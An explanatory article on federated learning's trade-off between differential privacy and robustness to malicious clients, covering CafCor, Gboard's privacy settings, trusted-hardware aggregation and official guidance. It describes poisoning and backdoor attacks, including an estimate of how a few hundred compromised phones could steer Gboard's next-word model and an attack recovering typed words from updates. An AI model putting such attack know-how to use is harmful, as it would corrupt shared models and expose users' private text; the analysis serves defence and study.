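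Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a small model with 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. The server chose the group of six updates with the smallest distance between its two most distant members, and averaged them. Batches of 10 records were enough when there was neither noise nor an attack. With 50 records per batch, training worked with either noise or an attack, but the two together noticeably weakened the defence. With 500, training worked despite both. They therefore described the conflict as a practical difficulty rather than a strict impossibility.

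They acknowledged that their condition is sufficient but not necessary for successful training, and Allouah and colleagues identify it as the weakness of the analysis. The condition has to hold in every round, so it does not account for noise cancelling over many rounds, which momentum relies on. Like Krum's guarantee, it also fails near convergence even without privacy noise.

Guerraoui and colleagues also proved that the training error can grow in proportion to $d$ even if the aggregation rule is reliable in every round. This growth isn't evidence of a conflict between privacy and robustness, because their proof uses a hypothetical rule that always outputs one honest client's noisy gradient. The error therefore comes from the noise, not an attack. The first term in the 2023 formula grows with $d$ in the same way when there are no attackers.

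### Noise that cancels between clients

The 2023 lower bound assumes that clients don't communicate with one another, so it doesn't cover secure aggregation, in which pairs of clients share seeds. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, use such seeds to reduce the accuracy lost to local noise. One client in each pair adds noise generated from the shared seed and the other subtracts it, as with masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds independent noise.

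The masks in secure aggregation hide each message completely. The 2025 algorithm, CafCor, instead adds about as much noise to each message as ordinary local privacy does, so the server can still compare messages and reduce the influence of outliers. Most of the paired noise then cancels in the average. The error grows with $f$ because the noise that honest clients share with malicious ones may not cancel, and malicious clients can also reveal their seeds to the server.

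The table compares the main part of the error due to privacy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ applies to all of one client's data, whereas in the 2023 theorem it applied to single records.

| Type of noise | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Local, independent for each client | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ |
| CafCor with $f$ malicious clients | $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
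| Central, added by a trusted server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

With 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor's error is on the order of six times the central error and 6% of the local error. Its advantage over local noise disappears if the number of malicious clients grows in proportion to the total.

CafCor also replaces SMEA with a much faster rule:

1. The server gives every client a weight of 1.
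2. It finds the direction in which the weighted messages vary most.
3. It reduces each client's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the weighted mean in that direction. The most distant client's weight falls to zero.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights add up to less than $n-2f$, then outputs the weighted mean from the stage with the smallest variance.

In the example with nine zeros and a 20, the mean is 2. The squared distances are 4 for each honest client and 324 for the attacker, so the honest weights fall to 0.99 and the attacker's to 0, which makes the next weighted mean 0. The rule needs at most $2f$ repetitions, while SMEA has to check trillions of groups.

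Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor on handwritten digits and clothing images with 100 clients and IID data. Five malicious clients used "A Little Is Enough", the attack that keeps malicious updates within the honest clients' range. The model reached 83% accuracy on the digits and 72% on the clothing, the same as training with central noise and no attackers. Training with local noise reached about 30% at best. If the malicious clients also gave their seeds to the server, CafCor's accuracy on the digits fell by eight percentage points.

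These results came with a weak privacy guarantee, with $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 40, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than a hundred billion. All four attacks in the paper aimed to damage the model's general performance, so the tests don't show whether CafCor stops backdoors.

A separate test on digit classification supports the theory about the median. Five of 15 clients trained on wrong labels, and a trusted server added noise for record-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 13.7$. Models trained with CafCor's aggregation rule reached about 90% accuracy, while those trained with the median, trimmed mean or geometric median reached at most slightly over 50%.

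Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm with shared seeds could have a lower error. Their theorem also doesn't settle what is possible under full secure aggregation, where the server can't compare noisy messages but clients can prove that their updates obey a length limit.

### Can more noise make a model generalise better?

All these bounds concern the loss on the clients' training data. The loss on new data also depends on the generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on new data and on its training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) found that local noise can either widen or narrow this gap when some clients are malicious.

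The proof uses an attack that combines membership inference and poisoning. The attackers can read every honest client's noisy messages and know all the training records except one.

1. For many rounds, the malicious clients send harmless updates and collect the honest clients' messages.
2. They use these messages to test whether the unknown record is a certain record they have in mind.
3. They then send updates that depend on the result, while staying close enough to the honest updates for SMEA to accept them.

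The final model then depends heavily on a single record, so it may perform much worse on new data than on its training data.

More noise makes the second step less reliable, but it also spreads out the honest updates and gives the attackers more freedom in the third. When privacy is weak, the membership test still works despite the noise, and the generalisation error grows in proportion to the noise. When privacy is strong, the test fails often enough that more noise reduces the error. Boudou and colleagues say that the privacy levels people use in practice usually fall in the weak range, where more noise increases the error.

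They tested the prediction with seven clients, because SMEA is too slow to run with many more. The malicious clients used a strong form of inner product manipulation instead of the attack from the proof. On artificial data and handwritten digits, with one malicious client, the generalisation error first rose and then fell as the noise increased. The pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs was similar but harder to interpret. On the artificial data, the attack did much more damage when three of the seven clients were malicious.

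The generalisation error falls at high noise levels because a model that consists almost entirely of noise does equally badly on training data and new data. The training error still grows with the noise, as the 2023 theorem requires, so the fall doesn't mean that strong privacy produces a good model.

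## What do deployed systems do?

Noise that ruins a model trained by four clients does little harm to one trained by thousands. Google relies on this to train models for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings for 20 models that suggest the next word or rank candidate words as people type. All 20 used client-level differential privacy, with at least 6,500 phones per round, but only two also used secure aggregation. From then on, Google required differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard.

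### Gboard's settings

Each phone clips its update to a length of at most $S$, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of $7S$ to every weight in the sum of the updates. Dividing the sum by the number of phones, 6,500, reduces the noise to about $0.0011S$. A round of 500 phones with noise of $0.54S$ would leave the same amount in the average, and Xu and colleagues found that the two settings produced similarly good models. The larger round protects each phone's privacy better because it adds 13 times as much noise to the sum.

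The usual calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes that phones are picked at random, which Google can't do, so Gboard uses an algorithm called DP-FTRL. It adds noise to totals over blocks of rounds, so the sum of 1,000 rounds contains noise from at most ten blocks instead of 1,000 separate rounds. The privacy guarantee depends on how often one phone takes part. A timer makes each phone wait two to six days before taking part again, and no phone took part more than eight times in training any of the models.

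For the seven models that rank candidate words, $\varepsilon$ was between 5.13 and 9.56 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. For the 13 next-word models, Xu and colleagues report a related measure, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 5 to 15 under the standard conversion. At an $\varepsilon$ of 5.13, a membership attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 17%. At 9.56, the guarantee sets no useful limit on the true-positive rate of such an attack.

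Despite the noise, the American English model was about as accurate as its predecessor, which Google had trained without differential privacy, although people chose its suggestions slightly less often.

Secure aggregation was harder to use because it slowed training noticeably and scaled poorly to large rounds. For the other 18 models, users had to trust the server to add the noise and not to examine individual updates. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) shows that such updates can reveal what a user typed. Its attack on federated training of Gboard's next-word model recovered the words with high accuracy, and often their order.

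### What limits a malicious phone?

Google chose these measures to protect honest users, and most do little to stop an attacker who modifies the software on a phone.

| Measure | Benefit for honest users | Limit on a malicious phone |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping on the phone | Bounds one phone's effect on the model | None if the attacker skips it |
| Noise on the server | Hides one phone's contribution | Weak against repeated updates |
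| 6,500 phones per round | Allows more noise for the same accuracy | Dilutes an update, but only if its length is limited |
| Timer on the phone | Limits how often one phone contributes | None if the attacker disables it |
| Secure aggregation (two models) | Hides individual updates from the server | None, and the server can't clip the updates itself |

In the British English next-word model, the noise offers little protection against an attacker who sends updates over many rounds. The model trained for 980 rounds on an estimated 2.38 million phones, with a clipping bound of about 5. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the phones, those 238 phones would send about 640 updates in total. Even with every update within the bound, they could move the model by about 0.5 in a chosen direction, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of less than 0.02. The server's learning rate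 scales both figures equally. Whether 0.5 is enough for a backdoor depends on the phrase and the model, but the main obstacles are dilution by other users' updates and honest users whose typing contradicts the backdoor.

With secure aggregation over 6,500 phones, an attacker who controls one phone and ignores the clipping bound can send values thousands of times larger than an honest phone would. Without secure aggregation, the server could clip updates again as they arrive, although the published algorithm doesn't include this step.

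### Moving the server's work into trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets outsiders verify which code it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip maker. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected TEEs to play a larger role as keyboards adopted generative AI.

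Meta had earlier used a trusted execution environment (TEE) in its production system, described in *Papaya* (2021). Each client covered its update with random noise and sent the TEE an encrypted seed for that noise. Because the TEE received only seeds, it could help the server recover the sum of the updates, but it couldn't compare them or reject a bad one. Outsiders also couldn't verify the TEE's code. For its later system for collecting statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), Meta publishes the TEE's code and the code's fingerprint. Before a device sends anything, it checks the fingerprint and the program's settings, and verifies that the encryption key came from the TEE.

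In Google's newer design, which Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) present in *Confidential Federated Computations*, the TEEs do read the updates. A central program called the ledger, itself in a TEE, controls who can decrypt them:

1. The phone computes its update and receives the ledger's public key, its attestation and an access policy. The policy lists every program that may process the update and how many times.
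2. The phone checks the attestation and the policy. If it accepts both, it encrypts the update, attaches the policy so that nobody can change it later, and uploads the result.
3. A program in another TEE asks the ledger for the decryption key. The ledger checks the program's attestation and settings against the policy, and whether the program has already used up its permitted number of accesses.
4. The program clips and adds up the updates, adds noise, and releases only the noisy total.

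Without the limit on accesses, an operator might repeat the calculation to average away the noise, or run it with and without one phone and subtract the results. Restarting the ledger to erase its records would also erase the keys.

Fake clients threaten privacy less here than under secure aggregation where each client adds part of the noise. The TEE adds all the noise, so a phone keeps its privacy guarantee even if every other client in the round is fake.

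### Could the hardware filter updates?

This design could resolve much of the conflict between filtering and secrecy. The program that adds up the updates can also clip them, so a malicious phone can't skip that step. RoFL also prevents phones from skipping it, but uses zero-knowledge proofs that take a client minutes to compute. The policy could also specify a program that runs FLTrust or FLAME on the decrypted updates without showing them to the operator.

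However, adding a filter would complicate the privacy calculation. In a plain sum of clipped updates, replacing one client's update changes the result by at most $2S$. With a filter, the replacement might also cause the server to reject ten other clients, and the sum could change by up to $12S$. The noise would have to cover this larger change, unless the filter were designed to limit it.

The filter's code would also have to be public. Google's design allows secret code only if it processes one user's data at a time and stores nothing between users, whereas most filters compare clients. An attacker could therefore study the filter and test attacks on it. The operator wouldn't learn which clients the filter had rejected unless the policy allowed it, and publishing that list would reveal which honest clients had unusual data.

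Eichner and colleagues also describe a version in which phones upload encrypted training data and the TEEs compute the updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presents a prototype of this for models too large to train on a phone. An attacker could no longer write an update directly, which would rule out model replacement. Attacks that use mislabelled data would still work, and honest users would have to let their data leave the phone, though only in encrypted form.

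### What clients have to trust

Clients who no longer trust the operator with their updates have to trust the hardware instead. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. Their argument doesn't cover physical attacks, processor flaws or side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing or memory use. With the AMD processors that Google uses, for example, a given value at a given memory address always looks the same when encrypted, so the host can see whether the value has changed.

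An attacker who learned the noise through such a leak could subtract it and get the exact sum, and one who stole the ledger's key could read every update encrypted under it. Google's older system combined updates in memory as they arrived, but the new one stores them encrypted until a program processes them, so a stolen key could expose many at once. The keys expire, but a TEE has no reliable clock, so an operator who gave it the wrong time could keep old updates readable longer than promised.

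Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. Google publishes the source code, and an independent non-profit runs a public log of the programs and policies that phones may accept, but outsiders still have to read the code to judge its safety. Google signs the approvals, and as of March 2025 its production system didn't also require an independent auditor's signature. The attestation covers only the server, so a malicious phone can still upload anything.

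Apple's system encrypts updates with new keys each round, combines the updates in memory and uses differential privacy, according to Eichner and colleagues. They note that Apple has not published its phone or server code. Outsiders therefore can't check how the server handles individual updates.

### A consortium of hospitals or banks

A consortium knows its members and can bind them by contract, audit their systems and sue any that insert a backdoor. The European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency note in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) that organisations can also put more expertise and money into security than phone owners can.

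Gboard's privacy settings wouldn't work for a group of ten hospitals. The same noise would leave $0.7S$ on every weight of the average, 650 times the $0.0011S$ it leaves with 6,500 phones. The hospitals could use less noise, but then each one's update would be easier to detect in the average.

An audit also needs evidence about clients' contributions. The EDPS describes assessing a client's contribution either by asking for statistics about its data or by adding its local model to the global one and testing whether the result improves. Both methods require information about individual clients, and neither is well suited to finding a backdoor.

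A TEE could store each member's updates as evidence without showing them to the other members. If someone later found a backdoor, an agreed audit program could examine the stored updates, but only if the members had included it in the access policy before uploading anything and the keys had not expired. To investigate a backdoor a year later, a consortium would have to keep its members' updates recoverable for a year, which increases the damage if the hardware's security fails.

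### What official guidance recommends

The EDPS report recommends both kinds of defence without mentioning that they conflict. It suggests examining clients' updates for statistical outliers to protect the model's integrity. It suggests secure aggregation or other multi-party computation, TEEs and differential privacy to protect confidentiality. An organisation that adopted ordinary secure aggregation could not run the outlier checks. Multi-party computation and TEEs could run those checks on hidden updates, but the report doesn't discuss this use. The report states that it is not an EDPS policy position.

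The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *Federated learning* covers only privacy. It advises organisations to combine federated training with secure aggregation, differential privacy or homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. It doesn't discuss backdoors or robust aggregation, so an organisation could follow all of it and still have no defence against a malicious client. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a change in UK data law.

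NIST (2025) describes some backdoor defences that work with secure aggregation because they examine only the global model, not the clients' updates. One searches for a small input pattern that reliably changes the finished model's answers. Another trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from models with backdoors, which requires training thousands of models for comparison. NIST warns that most backdoor defences target image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that semantic triggers would be harder to find.

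NIST also discusses differential privacy as a defence against attacks that change a model's answers to a few chosen inputs. It notes that the added noise can lower accuracy and recommends weighing this loss for each application.

### Evidence of real attacks

The backdoor and membership attacks described so far are research demonstrations. Suliman and Leith targeted the model behind Gboard, a real product, and showed what an attacker could recover, but they did not report that anyone had spied on its users.

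A lack of public incidents would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An honest-but-curious server can run a membership test on updates it already has, so nobody else would notice. If a backdoor's trigger is a rare phrase on someone's phone, the operator may never see it, and secure aggregation leaves no individual updates to check afterwards.

Attacks on face recognition are easier to count than attacks on a federated keyboard because the attacker has to submit an image to the company, while the keyboard's operator has no comparable view of the inputs. NIST reports that ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

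Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a backdoor, and that if it does, there is a 5% chance that anyone would discover and publish it. When no one has reported one, the chance that the system contains a backdoor falls only to about 19%.
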